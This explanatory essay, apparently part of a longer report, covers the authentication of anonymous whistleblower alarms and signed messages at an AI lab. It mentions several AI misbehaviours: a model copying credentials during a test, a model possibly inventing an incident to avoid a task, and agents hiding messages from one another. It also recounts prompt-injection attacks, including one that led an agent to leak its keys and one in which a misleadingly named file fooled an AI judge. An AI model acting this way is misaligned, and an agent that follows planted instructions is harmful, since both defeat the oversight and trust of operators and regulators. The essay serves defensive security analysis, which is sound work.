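StealthNote is a website where people can post anonymously as members of an organisation. It needs no list because it relies on Google, which already has a record of who has an account at each company that uses its office software. If Larkfield uses this software, Chloe logs in with her work account, and Google returns a signed token containing her email address and the company's domain. Her browser turns this into a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a token from Google for someone at Larkfield. The proof leaves out her address and covers a temporary public key that readers can use to verify her posts.

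Sigstore uses a similar token but puts the account name in a public certificate, whereas StealthNote hides it. Larkfield administers the accounts in both cases, so it can create one for an employee who doesn't exist. Its administrators may also be able to see from their records that Chloe logged in to StealthNote that evening.

Trapp's laboratory built prototypes of three other proofs that work with systems companies already have.

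**The company network.** Large companies use known blocks of internet addresses. If Chloe connects to Psst's server from her desk, the server can recognize Larkfield's address and give her a signed token confirming that the connection came from Larkfield's network. Her browser hides the visit from her employer by disguising it as a connection to a popular website. However, a visitor on the company's network could get the same token, and small firms often have no address block of their own.

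Sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub already check work email addresses. With a browser extension, Chloe can prove that one of these sites has confirmed her Larkfield address without revealing the address. Former employees can also use this method if they verified their address before they left.

Mail servers automatically sign outgoing email to combat spam. The tool gives Chloe a random shopping list, which she sends from her work address to her private one. She then uploads the email, which carries the company's signature. Because the list is random, she can't reuse an email a colleague once sent her.

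The signed email is convenient because Chloe can use the signature from Larkfield's own server to authenticate herself without anyone there realising. But the company keeps a copy of the email, and investigators who knew how the tool worked could search for odd shopping lists. Chloe also sends the whole email to a server for checking, so whoever runs that server may see her address.

### When the regulator's reaction gives the reporter away

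Suppose that Chloe sends an anonymous alarm on Monday, and on Wednesday inspectors ask for a log that only four people can read. Larkfield now has four suspects, even though it has never seen the alarm. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, study how an auditor can avoid exposing a whistleblower in this way. The auditor supervises several organisations, receives confidential reports about them and repeatedly picks one to audit, and the organisations see every choice. They assume the worst case, in which an organisation knows the auditor's method and every other report, and only has to work out whether one particular report exists.

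They propose to make the choices partly random, so that an audit may have nothing to do with a report. To measure the protection, they compare two situations that differ by a single report. Write *R* for the reports including it, *R*′ for the reports without it, and *M* for the auditor's method. The method protects each report to the level δ if, for every set *A* of possible sequences of audits,

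Pr[*M*(*R*) ∈ *A*] ≤ Pr[*M*(*R*′) ∈ *A*] + δ

and the same holds with *R* and *R*′ exchanged. A single report can thus change the probability of any pattern of audits by at most δ. This is a form of differential privacy, a standard way to limit what published results reveal about one person's data.

The definition also limits how much Larkfield can learn by watching the audits. Let π be its initial estimate of the probability that the report exists. Without watching, it can be right with probability π or 1 − π, whichever is larger. Now suppose it adopts some rule for guessing from the audits. The rule correctly detects a real report with probability *t*, and wrongly suspects one with probability *f*. By the definition, *t* can't exceed *f* + δ. The rule is right with probability

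π*t* + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)

If π is ½, this equals ½ + ½(*t* − *f*), which is at most ½ + δ/2. The possible improvement is smaller for any other π, so watching the audits improves Larkfield's chance of being right by at most δ/2, whatever it believed beforehand. With δ = 0.1, that chance could rise from 50% to 55%.

This limit is an average over all outcomes, so at δ = 0.1 the definition alone would allow a method that completely exposed one report in ten and hid the others perfectly. Protection weakens if the same person reports repeatedly, because the limit for *k* reports is *k*δ/2.

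Randomised response is a traditional way to add randomness, and economists had already proposed it for whistleblowing. The auditor picks an organisation at random with probability *p*, and otherwise picks the one with the most reports. Suppose she supervises ten companies. With no reports, each has a 10% chance of an audit. After one report about Larkfield, its chance rises by 0.9(1 − *p*) to (1 − *p*) + *p*/10. To keep this increase to δ = 0.1, she must set *p* to about 0.89. She then audits Larkfield 20% of the time, even if it has a hundred reports and the other companies have none. Richter and Kusner prove that randomised response can never beat purely random choice by more than δ, however long the series of audits.

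Richter and Kusner's own method adds random noise to the number of reports about each organisation, audits the organisation with the highest result, and then restarts that organisation's count. At δ = 0.1, their formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 4 reports for a single audit, or about 6 for a series of 100. The noise hides a lead of one or two reports but not a lead of 30. In simulations, the method did much better than randomised response. They had no data from real audits, and they assume that the auditor doesn't leak.

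The guarantee suits slow-building concerns about a company better than urgent alarms. It limits how much one report can change the auditor's actions, but an alarm is meant to make somebody act. If Chloe were the only person to report the stolen credentials, a regulator who kept to δ = 0.1 could raise the chance of an inspection by at most ten percentage points. For an alarm this serious, the regulator will probably have to accept that her reaction may expose Chloe. She can still reduce the risk by visiting all companies often, so that one more visit doesn't stand out, and by asking for a month of logs from several teams instead of the one file Chloe mentioned.

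### Anonymous channels and open letters at AI companies

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter asking AI companies to provide a "verifiably anonymous" process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. The letter doesn't define the phrase, which could mean that recipients can verify that the sender is an employee, or that the sender can verify that nobody will identify her. A good process would allow both checks. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

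Since then, the EU AI Office has opened its online tool for whistleblowers, and SB 53 has required anonymous channels for staff but left companies to work out how to verify the reports. A company could use group signatures if someone else held the power to identify the signers. The law also requires monthly updates to the reporter, so the channel needs a way to reach her without revealing who she is.

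Outsiders can also use the channels for reporting flaws in AI models, but these channels have no common policy. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, compared twelve systems for reporting flaws and incidents and found that their rules on anonymity and disclosure vary widely. Their own system, FLARE-AI, prepares a single report for every developer, coordinating body and database it concerns, but the current demonstration version sends reports directly to only a few organisations. The announcement doesn't mention signatures, which would be useful because most recipients of a forwarded report have no contact with its author.

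Staff have mostly relied on organisers to check anonymous signatures on open letters. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, against Pentagon demands on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures, about half of them anonymous, and said the organisers were not connected to any AI company. According to Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire*, signers had to prove they had an email address at one of the two companies.

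A check of this kind stops most outsiders, but it can reveal the signer's identity to both the organisers and her employer. If the organisers send a confirmation link to her work address, her employer can find it, so Trapp rejected that method for Psst. Readers of the letter have to take the organisers' word for the anonymous half.

In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support tools for slowing automated AI research if necessary. A copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, contains 1,134 signers, of whom 267, about a quarter, are anonymous. Readers have no way to check an entry such as "Anonymous — Meta". The anonymous share was smaller than in February, perhaps because some of the signers' bosses had signed too, including Anthropic's chief executive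 and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

An organiser's list of names can endanger the people on it. IPTF's *Resilient Civic Participation* describes how a member of Venezuela's National Assembly published the names and identity numbers of people who had signed for a vote to remove President Chávez. Public employees on the list lost their jobs, and in 2018 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held the state responsible. IPTF proposes petitions without such a list, in which each signer proves she is eligible and can sign only once. A linkable ring signature could do the same for an open letter by AI company staff, if they had suitable keys.

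### The case for signing by name

Named alarms are easier to act on. The regulator can telephone Chloe and ask which account the model used and whether the credentials still work. If the alarm is malicious, Larkfield can hold her responsible, which discourages people from sending malicious alarms. Yu and colleagues argue that completely anonymous systems attract false reports, which damage the systems' credibility.

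Chloe can answer questions without giving her name if she includes a new public key in her alarm. The regulator encrypts its questions with this key and posts them on a public page. Chloe signs her answers with the matching private key, so the regulator knows they come from the person who raised the alarm. But this takes longer than a telephone call, and every answer may contain details that help identify her.

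Malice is harder to deal with. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a real incident happens once in a thousand days. A resentful employee who sent a false alarm every month would send about 33 for each real incident. The regulator couldn't tell from basic ring signatures that they all came from him, but linkable ones would carry the same tag, which she could ignore after the second or third false alarm without learning his name. That limits the damage from repeated abuse but doesn't punish the first false alarm. To punish it, somebody must be able to identify the signer. The least bad option for this is a group signature with an opener outside the company, especially if several people must agree before anyone can open a signature.

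Anonymous reporters can also help each other. Psst's digital safe keeps a report encrypted until somebody else reports the same kind of problem at the same company. To do this, Trapp's prototype splits the encrypted report among independent servers, which release their pieces only when there is a match. Neither person then has to speak up alone, and the second report makes the first more credible. The method would work well for a worry about falling safety standards, but it doesn't suit an alarm about a test that is still running, because Chloe may be the only person who has noticed.

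If Chloe reports such a test anonymously, she should point the regulator to evidence that doesn't depend on her, such as an entry in the monitor's log or the number of an ignored alarm. She may later need to prove that she made the report, for instance if Larkfield dismisses her. She can prepare for this when she makes the ring signature by deriving Ana's and Ben's numbers from a secret value instead of picking them at random. If she reveals that value, everyone can see that their numbers came from it and that only hers required a private key. Until then she has to hide the value well, because anyone who finds it can also prove that she signed.

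## Can an AI model check a signature, or sign an alarm itself?

Suppose alarm 418 was right, and the model under test did copy the credentials. Larkfield's safety officer wants the model to say where it put them, and promises that the company won't delete it if it answers truthfully. The model receives her promise as text, like everything else it reads. It has seen many invented scenarios in testing, and this may be one of them. Anyone with access to its input could also type the same promise in her name.

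Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how they should behave. *Claude's Constitution* tells Claude to assume by default that it is not talking with Anthropic, and to be "suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic". The version on Anthropic's website has the same passage. Claude should comply with a request to pause or stop if it genuinely comes from the company, and can be less wary of an unverified message that asks it to be more cautious.

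This works for stop orders, because obeying a forged one usually wastes only time. It doesn't help with the safety officer's promise, or with a message that an alarm was false and the test may continue. The model needs some way to verify who sent those, and the passage doesn't provide one.

### Honesty strings and tags

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes a method that needs no cryptography. The company picks an "honesty string", a sequence of characters, and commits to telling its models only the truth wherever it includes that string. It announces the policy publicly so that models learn about it from their training data, and filters the string out of users' input. Researchers can still deceive models in experiments if they leave the string out. Finnveden mainly had deals in mind, such as paying a model for evidence that its goals differ from the company's,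 but the safety officer could also use the string for her promise.

Finnveden also considered a key pair, in which the model would know the public key and only a few people would hold the private one. But he knew of no scheme that would let a language model check a signature in its own forward pass, the single run through its network that produces the next word or piece of a word. The model would have to rely on an outside program. He guessed that protecting that program from tampering would be about as hard as making the filter work, so the key pair would add little.

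Forethought's rough research note *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (May 2026) turns the idea into rules for an imaginary AI company. An opening and a closing tag replace the string, so that the promise of honesty covers only the text between them. Only appointed "Honesty Protocol Administrators" may use the tags. The security team has to stop anyone else from using them, mainly by filtering the tags and close imitations out of users' input and internal tools. The company logs every authorised use and any unauthorised use it discovers. Each quarter, a compliance officer reviews the log and publishes a report on whether the company followed the policy.

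The draft has two exceptions. Early training data may contain the tags next to false statements, because the company wants its models to learn from real discussions of the policy. The company may also test a model with lies between the tags if the model has to withstand any input and filtering is impossible, but it must first train that model not to rely on the tags.

Forethought leaves open whether to publish the tags. Publishing them would give models more evidence that the policy is real, but it would also help people get false statements past the filter. The draft also forbids the company from removing examples of its own violations from the training data, so a later model could learn how well the company had kept its word.

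### What the model has to take on trust

An honesty tag works like a password. Anyone who gets it past the filter can attach it to any statement, whereas a signature is valid for only one text. But a model that relies on signatures still has to take other things on trust:

| Method | What the model takes on trust |
|---|---|
| Filtered tags | The filter keeps other people's tags out |
| Signature, checked by an outside program | The program reports the true result, the public key is the right one, and nobody has stolen the private key |
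| Signature, checked by the model itself | The public key is the right one, nobody has stolen the private key, and the model made no mistake in the calculation |

With all three methods, the authorised sender could also be lying. Neither tags nor signatures protect a model from its own developer, because whoever trains the model can change the public key in its memory, which is its trust anchor. The developer usually supplies the checking program as well. Forethought considers letting the model compare the honesty string with a published hash, but notes that the company could fake the result of that check too.

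Signatures do have an advantage when the message comes from outside the company. Larkfield's regulator can't use the company's tags without its help, but she can sign a message with her own key. Signatures also work when a model runs on somebody else's servers, where the developer has no filter. For such cases, Forethought recommends training the model to understand that the tags may be unreliable.

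### Can a model do the calculation itself?

A model that can run code can verify a signature almost instantly, but then it relies on the machine that runs the code. Later research on what models can compute without running code has mostly studied hash functions, which are only one part of checking a signature.

In *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks*, Domunco, Draguns and colleagues (2026) built hash functions out of the kind of layers that make up a language model, to find out whether AI agents could use such functions to hide messages to each other. Keccak, the function behind the SHA-3 standard, scrambles its input in rounds, and each round took about six layers. A reduced-size version with 24 rounds took 146 layers for one block of input, and by their formula each further block adds 146 more. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 126 layers. A better construction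 might need fewer, and whether ordinary training could produce any such construction is an open question. After the hash, verifying an Ed25519 signature takes a few hundred more sequential steps, on numbers of up to 77 digits.

*Think Fast* (2026) also tests existing models on a much easier version of the task, computing chains of made-up hash functions in a single forward pass. Those functions have only 256 possible outputs, whereas SHA-256 has 2^256.

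A model can also work through a calculation step by step. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) tests this with MD5, an old hash function that is no longer safe for signatures. To hash a text of up to 55 bytes, the model has to call simple tools 196 times in the right order and copy exact numbers from one call to the next. If errors were independent, a model that got each call right 99% of the time would reach the correct hash 14% of the time, and one that got each call right 99.9% of the time would reach it 82% of the time. A mistake would nearly always make a genuine message look forged, because the wrong hash wouldn't match. It would be more dangerous if the model skipped the calculation and wrote that the signature was valid.

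*From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization (2026)* moves the check out of the model. The operator signs a list of permitted actions, and a separate program, the gate, compares each action the model attempts with that list. Unsigned text may still influence what the model attempts, but it can't authorise anything. The paper proves that an attacker has a negligible chance of getting an unauthorised action past the gate if the signature scheme and the hash function are secure.

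Similarly, when Larkfield's control program receives a stop order, it halts the model whether or not the model believes the order. But no gate can make the model believe the safety officer's promise. For that, filtered tags are probably more practical at present, with signatures reserved for messages from outsiders.

### Who holds an agent's key?

Larkfield also runs an AI agent that reads logs and reports overnight and may raise alarms. The company could keep the agent's signing key in its own service, issue a key to that one agent, or put the key in hardware that the agent can ask to use.

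**A key in the company's service.** Anthropic and Google already attach something like a signature to parts of their models' output. When Claude reasons before answering, Anthropic's service returns the reasoning with a field called "signature", which lets the service check later that the reasoning came from Claude. Google's Gemini 3 models have a similar field that also covers requests to use tools. According to *Beyond Training*, the provider can use these fields to check that nobody has altered the material, but third parties can't use them to verify where it came from.

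The cryptographer Matthew Green examined these fields in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) and concluded that Anthropic's "signature" is apparently not a true signature. The reasoning seems to be encrypted in a way that reveals tampering, so only someone with the secret key can check it. Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's services rejected altered blocks but accepted unaltered ones in a different conversation, even under another customer's account, so Green inferred that each company probably uses one key for all its customers. If Larkfield's service signed alarms this way, the regulator couldn't check them, and someone could replay an old alarm in a new context.

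A model can also leave a recognisable mark without a key. Before it picks each word, it calculates a probability for every possible one. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature (2025)* shows that these probabilities follow a geometric pattern, a high-dimensional ellipse, which differs between models and is impractical to imitate for large ones. The checker needs to know the ellipse, which works like a shared secret key, so the paper describes a hypothetical law that makes companies deposit it with a trusted third party. This could help settle a dispute about which model wrote an alarm, if somebody had kept the probabilities as well as the text, but it wouldn't show who had asked the model to write it.

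Its own key and certificate would distinguish Larkfield's night agent from other agents that run the same model. Workload identity, which gives running programs short-lived certificates, can supply both. But if the key is in a file or in ordinary memory, the agent's tools may be able to read it. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the agent framework OpenClaw lost private keys in under five minutes because of instructions planted in an email.

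A hardware keystore prevents this kind of theft, but Sambrook and Sovio, who work at Huawei, point out that once an agent is allowed to request signatures, the device can't distinguish a request that reflects the operator's intention from one planted in a document the agent read. An attacker can then use the key without stealing it, by getting the agent to request a signature.

### Five layers of defence

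Sambrook and Sovio put four layers of checks in front of the hardware, which is the fifth:

1. The operator registers the agent and the keystore, each with its own key.
2. Each conversation gets a short-lived session that records the operator's original request before the agent reads anything from outside.
3. Fixed rules limit which tools the agent may use and how many signatures it may request. If the operator knows in advance which document the agent should sign, she registers its hash, and the system refuses any other document.
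4. A second AI model judges whether the requested signature fits the operator's original request.
5. The hardware signs without releasing the key.

If the operator hasn't registered a hash, or the agent has fetched material from the web, a person must approve the signature. If nobody answers in time, the system does not sign.

The test used three models and planted instructions in the material the agents read. Without the defences, 26 of 144 attacks (18.1%) succeeded. In 108 of the 144 attacks, the attacker wanted the agent to sign a wrong document, and keeping the key in a keystore was not enough to stop 18 of them. With all five layers of defence, none of the 144 attacks succeeded. The models also completed all 20 legitimate tasks they attempted.

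The result for wrong documents follows from the registered hashes, since a different document can't match them. The AI judge was much less reliable. The operator had asked for a signature on "contract.txt", and the judge blocked every attempt to substitute a file called "appendix_b.txt". It blocked none in 60 trials when the substitute was called "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", and 44 of those attacks succeeded.

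In a further test without registered hashes, requests that got past the judge needed human approval, and again no attack succeeded. But the test counted a request as blocked when the time for approval ran out, so it didn't measure whether a person would have noticed the substitution. Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge that people who see many such requests may approve them without looking closely. They ran the attacks on a keystore simulated in software, and confirmed that the system also works with a physical TPM. They argue that the results should carry over because the checks don't depend on the device.

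This design is a poor fit for alarms. Larkfield can't register an alarm's hash in advance, because nobody knows what the agent will find. Every alarm would therefore need human approval, and one raised at 02:14 might lapse because nobody was awake to approve it. The approver could also be the manager who doesn't want to hear about the problem.

Larkfield should instead let the agent sign alarms without approval, using a key whose certificate permits nothing else, and keep the stricter rules for stop orders and retractions. It should also be careful about limiting the number of signatures. In the experiments, an agent could sign 15 times per session. If that limit applied to alarms, an attacker could plant instructions to send 15 false ones, and the agent would be unable to sign a real one for the rest of the session.

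### Signed web requests

The most visible signatures by AI agents are on their visits to websites. Many sites block automated visitors, and any program can claim to be a well-known company's agent, so some companies sign their agents' requests. OpenAI does this for ChatGPT's agent, using a scheme called Web Bot Auth:

1. The company publishes its public keys at a fixed location on its own website.
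2. When the agent requests a page, the company's software signs a few details, including the name of the site and the times between which the signature is valid.
3. The request also contains a pointer to the published keys.
4. The site fetches the right key, verifies the signature, and decides whether to admit the agent.

The site receives the keys over a secure connection to the company's domain, so its trust anchors are the certificate authorities that browsers rely on.

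The signature shows which company operates the agent. It doesn't identify the user who gave the agent its task or show why the agent visited the page. The company's software signs a request the same way whether the user wanted it or a hidden instruction on another page caused it. The model doesn't hold the key and may have no information about the signature.

If an agent submitted an alarm through a regulator's web form, such a signature might not cover the text, because the scheme requires the software to sign the name of the site but not a hash of the submitted content. Like a password login, the signature would identify the operator only to the regulator's server, not to later readers. The agent therefore has to sign the alarm itself as well as the request that delivers it.

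### What an alarm signed by an agent establishes

The strength of the evidence depends on where Larkfield keeps the key:

| Location of the key | What a valid signature shows | What else could have caused it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's service | The service signed this text | Anyone who controls the service, or a planted instruction |
| A file that belongs to one agent | Somebody or something with that agent's key signed this text | A thief with a copy of the key, or a planted instruction |
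| Hardware that the agent can use | The device signed this text on request | Anyone who controls the agent's machine, or a planted instruction |

Planted instructions appear in every row because an agent that follows them does request the signature. Even a hardware report confirming the approved model and software wouldn't reveal the problem, since the attacker changed only what the model read. A signature also doesn't show that the alarm is true or that the model believes it. The model may have misread a log or invented an incident to get out of a task.

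The regulator can still use the alarm as a lead. She can check the log entries it cites, which is easier if the agent signs both the alarm and a hash of everything it had read in that session. Larkfield then can't alter that material unnoticed, and investigators can search it for a planted instruction.

A second agent's confirmation adds little evidence if both agents read the same documents, because one planted sentence could set off both. An ordinary program that reads the raw logs and doesn't follow instructions in them would provide stronger confirmation, even if it is much less capable than the agents.

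## What happens when a key or the root is stolen, or must be replaced?

If an intruder copies one of Larkfield's private keys, the damage depends on how high the key is in the hierarchy.

| Stolen key | What the thief can forge | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| One signer's, such as the monitor's | Alarms and all-clears in that signer's name, until the certificate expires within a week | The safety authority revokes the certificate and certifies a new key |
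| The safety authority's | Certificates for any number of monitors and officers, and so alarms, stop orders and retractions | The holders of the root key revoke the authority's certificate and certify a new authority, which issues new certificates to all 50 signers |
| The root key | Certificates for any authority, and so anything Larkfield signs | Every relying party removes the old trust anchor and gets a new one by a route outside the system |

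A thief can also use the upper keys to block genuine alarms. The safety authority signs its list of revoked certificates, so a thief with the authority's key can add the monitor's certificate to that list, and the regulator's software will then reject the monitor's alarms.

Larkfield can also lose a key without a theft. If the device that holds the safety authority's key breaks and there is no backup, the failure doesn't let anyone forge anything, but it stops the authority from renewing the signers' weekly certificates.

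### Revocation

A revocation list is a file that an authority signs and publishes at regular intervals. It contains the serial number and revocation date of each revoked certificate, often the reason, and the date of the next list. Recipients may keep using their copy until the next list is due. Larkfield's root publishes a list every quarter, so if a thief takes the safety authority's key in the first week of a quarter, the regulator's software could go on accepting that authority for nearly three months, even if Larkfield publishes an emergency list the same day. Larkfield should therefore also telephone the regulator.

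Software can query the authority about one certificate at a time, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), instead of downloading a list. The answer can be more recent, but the query goes to a server that Larkfield runs. If Chloe has sent the regulator an alarm under her own name, Larkfield can see that somebody outside is checking her certificate. Downloading a list reveals much less, because everyone downloads the same file.

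If its signers' certificates lasted only an hour, Larkfield could do without revocation. But it could then remove an inconvenient signer by not renewing the signer's certificate. A revocation at least leaves a signed and dated entry, which Larkfield may later have to explain.

### When the revocation data is missing

Suppose alarm 419 arrives and its signature and certificates verify, but the regulator's revocation list is out of date and Larkfield's server doesn't respond. The regulator's software will reject the alarm if its policy is "hard fail" and accept it if the policy is "soft fail".

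Web browsers have mostly used soft fail, because revocation servers break down often and hard fail would lock people out of working websites. In 2012, Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, compared soft fail to a seat belt that snaps when you crash, because an attacker who can intercept a connection can usually block the revocation check too.

For alarms, hard fail has a worse problem, because anyone who can take the revocation server offline, including Larkfield's own managers, can silence every signer there. Innocent outages also tend to coincide with incidents. If the server were down at random 1% of the time, the safety officer would lose, under hard fail, about one of the 90 true alarms in the earlier example. But if staff responded to half of all real incidents by disconnecting the part of the network that contained the revocation server, she would lose 45.

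The right policy depends on whether it is worse to believe a forgery or to discard a genuine message:

| Message | What to do if revocation data is missing |
|---|---|
| Alarm | Treat it as provisionally genuine, and telephone the control room |
| Stop order | Halt the model, then confirm the order |
| All-clear | Reject it, and ask why no valid one has arrived |
| Retraction, release approval or new trust anchor | Reject it until the data arrives |

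With soft fail, the regulator's software should keep a permanent record of every revocation it receives, so that a thief can't bring a revoked key back into use by blocking the latest list.

### Proving when somebody signed

On 5 November, two days after alarm 418, Larkfield revokes the monitor's certificate and announces that someone stole the key on 1 November. The certificate standard lets an authority include an earlier date like this in a revocation. The company may be telling the truth, or it may be using the claim to disown the alarm.

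A trusted timestamp settles part of this. When the monitor signs an alarm, its software sends a hash of the signed alarm to an independent timestamping service. The service, which never sees the text, adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result. The regulator then knows that the alarm existed by 02:15 on 3 November, so nobody could have forged it after the revocation or with a key stolen after that time. The timestamp can't rule out a thief who was already active on 1 November. She should ask Larkfield for evidence of that date, and meanwhile treat the revocation as a reason to investigate both the theft and the alarm.

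Sequence numbers can help expose a copied key. If a thief sends a forged alarm numbered 419 and the monitor later signs its own alarm 419, the regulator has two different texts with the same number and knows that something is wrong with the key or the monitor.

### Transparency logs

Stolen signers' keys are easier to detect than a false certificate, because the real signer may never see the certificate. A transparency log makes every certificate public. Its software hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash is left. With four entries *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the final hash is

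*H*( *H*( *H*(*a*), *H*(*b*) ), *H*( *H*(*c*), *H*(*d*) ) )

To prove that *c* is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of *d* and the combined hash of *a* and *b*. The regulator's software can then recompute the final hash and compare it with the one the operator has signed. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes, because a million is about 2^20. The operator can't change or delete an old entry without changing the final hash.

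The operator could still keep two logs and show them to different parties. To detect this, the regulator, the evaluator and Larkfield's staff have to compare the final hashes they received. Someone who knows how many night monitors Larkfield has also has to read the log, because a false certificate for a second monitor would look genuine.

### DigiNotar

Google's engineers designed such logs for web certificates after the failure of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority whose roots all major browsers accepted. The security firm Fox-IT investigated for the Dutch government and published its final report, *Black Tulip*, in 2012. An intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011 and issued at least 531 false certificates, the first on 10 July. One of them was valid for every Google site. The intruder didn't have to copy DigiNotar's private keys, which were in hardware security modules,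 because the modules signed what the compromised servers sent them.

DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and didn't warn the public. In August, somebody used that certificate to intercept connections to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. The interception was discovered on 28 August, when an Iranian user reported a warning in Chrome. The warning appeared because Google had built into Chrome a list of the authorities that could certify Google's sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it.

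Because the intruder had tampered with the records, DigiNotar didn't know every certificate it had to revoke. Its OCSP server returned "good" for any certificate that wasn't on the revoked list, even if DigiNotar had no record of issuing it. On 1 September the company changed the server to return "good" only for certificates in its records. Larkfield's server should work that way from the start.

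Browser makers then removed DigiNotar's roots. This also invalidated genuine certificates on Dutch government websites, and Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week at the government's request. DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of September.

A case from 2026 shows how much public logs have sped up the response to fraudulent certificates. Akamai's *When DNS Trust Breaks* describes how attackers took over the internet registries of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa and obtained at least 12 certificates for Google and YouTube addresses there. The logs recorded the first on 22 September, and the certificate authorities had revoked all 12 by 1 October, nine days later, compared with seven weeks for DigiNotar's Google certificate. The authorities had made no obvious mistake, because the attackers controlled the addresses when they applied. Google also blocked the certificates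 directly in Chrome, but users of other browsers depended on revocation checks.

### Storm-0558

In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US Secretary of Commerce and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated serious computer intrusions, linked the group to China in its March 2024 report.

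The key signed login tokens, which prove to Microsoft's services that a user has logged in. Microsoft created it in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But the company replaced these keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether after the process caused a large outage in 2021. It also didn't build an alarm to warn staff about old keys. Microsoft's services therefore still accepted the key two years later.

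The key was also supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checking software let the group use it for company and government accounts too. Larkfield's control program avoids this mistake by requiring a certificate that lists stop orders.

Microsoft learned of the intrusion from the State Department, which noticed unusual access to its mailboxes on 15 June 2023 and told the company the next day. The department had spotted the access in detailed logs that it paid extra for. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and reported that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. In September 2023 Microsoft had published a likely explanation, that the key had leaked through a file saved after a software crash. It found no such file containing the key, but didn't correct its account until March 2024.

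Larkfield should therefore have recipients enforce key expiry themselves, since a company that has stopped replacing its keys may not notice. Larkfield should also record every signature its signers make, so that the regulator can identify a forged alarm by checking whether it is missing from those records. Someone outside the company would need to hold a copy of them in case Larkfield wanted to disown a real alarm.

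### How The Update Framework limits the damage

The Update Framework is a system for distributing software updates that stays fairly safe when a thief has some of its keys. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues set out the design in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (2010). It divides the work among four roles, and the important roles need signatures from several keys. Larkfield could use it to distribute the list of keys that may sign safety messages:

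| Role | What it signs | Keys required | What a thief can do with one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys, and the number of signatures, that each role requires | 3 of 5, offline | Nothing |
| Targets | The list of keys that may sign alarms, stop orders and retractions | 2 of 3, offline | Nothing |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current lists | 1, online | Nothing without the timestamp key |
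| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot, with a new date every hour | 1, online | Hide a new list for a while |

The timestamp key is the most exposed, because the server uses it every hour. A thief who has it can keep re-signing an old snapshot with today's date, so that the regulator doesn't learn that Larkfield has removed a signer. The thief can't add a new signer. She also can't make the regulator's software accept a version older than the one it already has, because it rejects lower version numbers. The attack stops working when the old list expires.

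Suppose a thief has a 2% chance of stealing any given root key in a year, and the thefts are independent. With a single key, the chance of losing control of the root is 1 in 50. With three of five, it is

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008

or about 1 in 13,000. If all five keys are in devices of the same make, one design flaw could expose them together and the real risk would be much higher. Who should hold the five keys is a question of control as much as of security.

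To replace a root key, the holders sign a new root file with the required number of old keys and the required number of new ones. Recipients fetch these files in order, so a regulator who has missed three versions can go from version 4 to 5, 6 and 7, checking each file with the keys named in the previous one.

### Replacing a root on schedule

The internet's domain name system also replaces its root key by using the old key to sign the new one. Software called a resolver looks up the numerical address for a website's name, and many resolvers check signatures on the answers. Their trust anchor is the public half of a key managed by ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names.

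On 11 January 2025, ICANN published a new root key alongside the old one, in a list signed with the old key. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that a resolver that updates automatically waits at least 30 days before it trusts a new key, so an attacker would have to keep up a deception for over a month. This delay gives the owner of a stolen root key some time to react, but the thief can still use the stolen key to sign a successor.

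The first replacement had been due in October 2017, but ICANN postponed it for a year. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, by engineers at Verisign and ICANN, explains that some resolvers had begun to report which keys they trusted, but the reports were unreliable. Some reports listed keys that had never existed for the root, and some resolvers seemed to switch between having the new key and lacking it. Larkfield can ask each of its four relying parties whether it is ready, which ICANN couldn't do with millions of anonymous recipients.

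The new key began signing on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that ICANN declared the change complete four days later, while assessing reports that some systems had been affected. The old key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027.

There seem to have been few failures. Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, examined a year-old ASUS router that ran the manufacturer's latest software with signature checking switched on. The router trusted only the old key, so it rejected genuine answers, and Reddit's main page loaded without its images. The owner had done nothing wrong, and the manufacturer had had 21 months to add the new key. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes an administrator's report of undelivered email on servers running older versions of Ubuntu.

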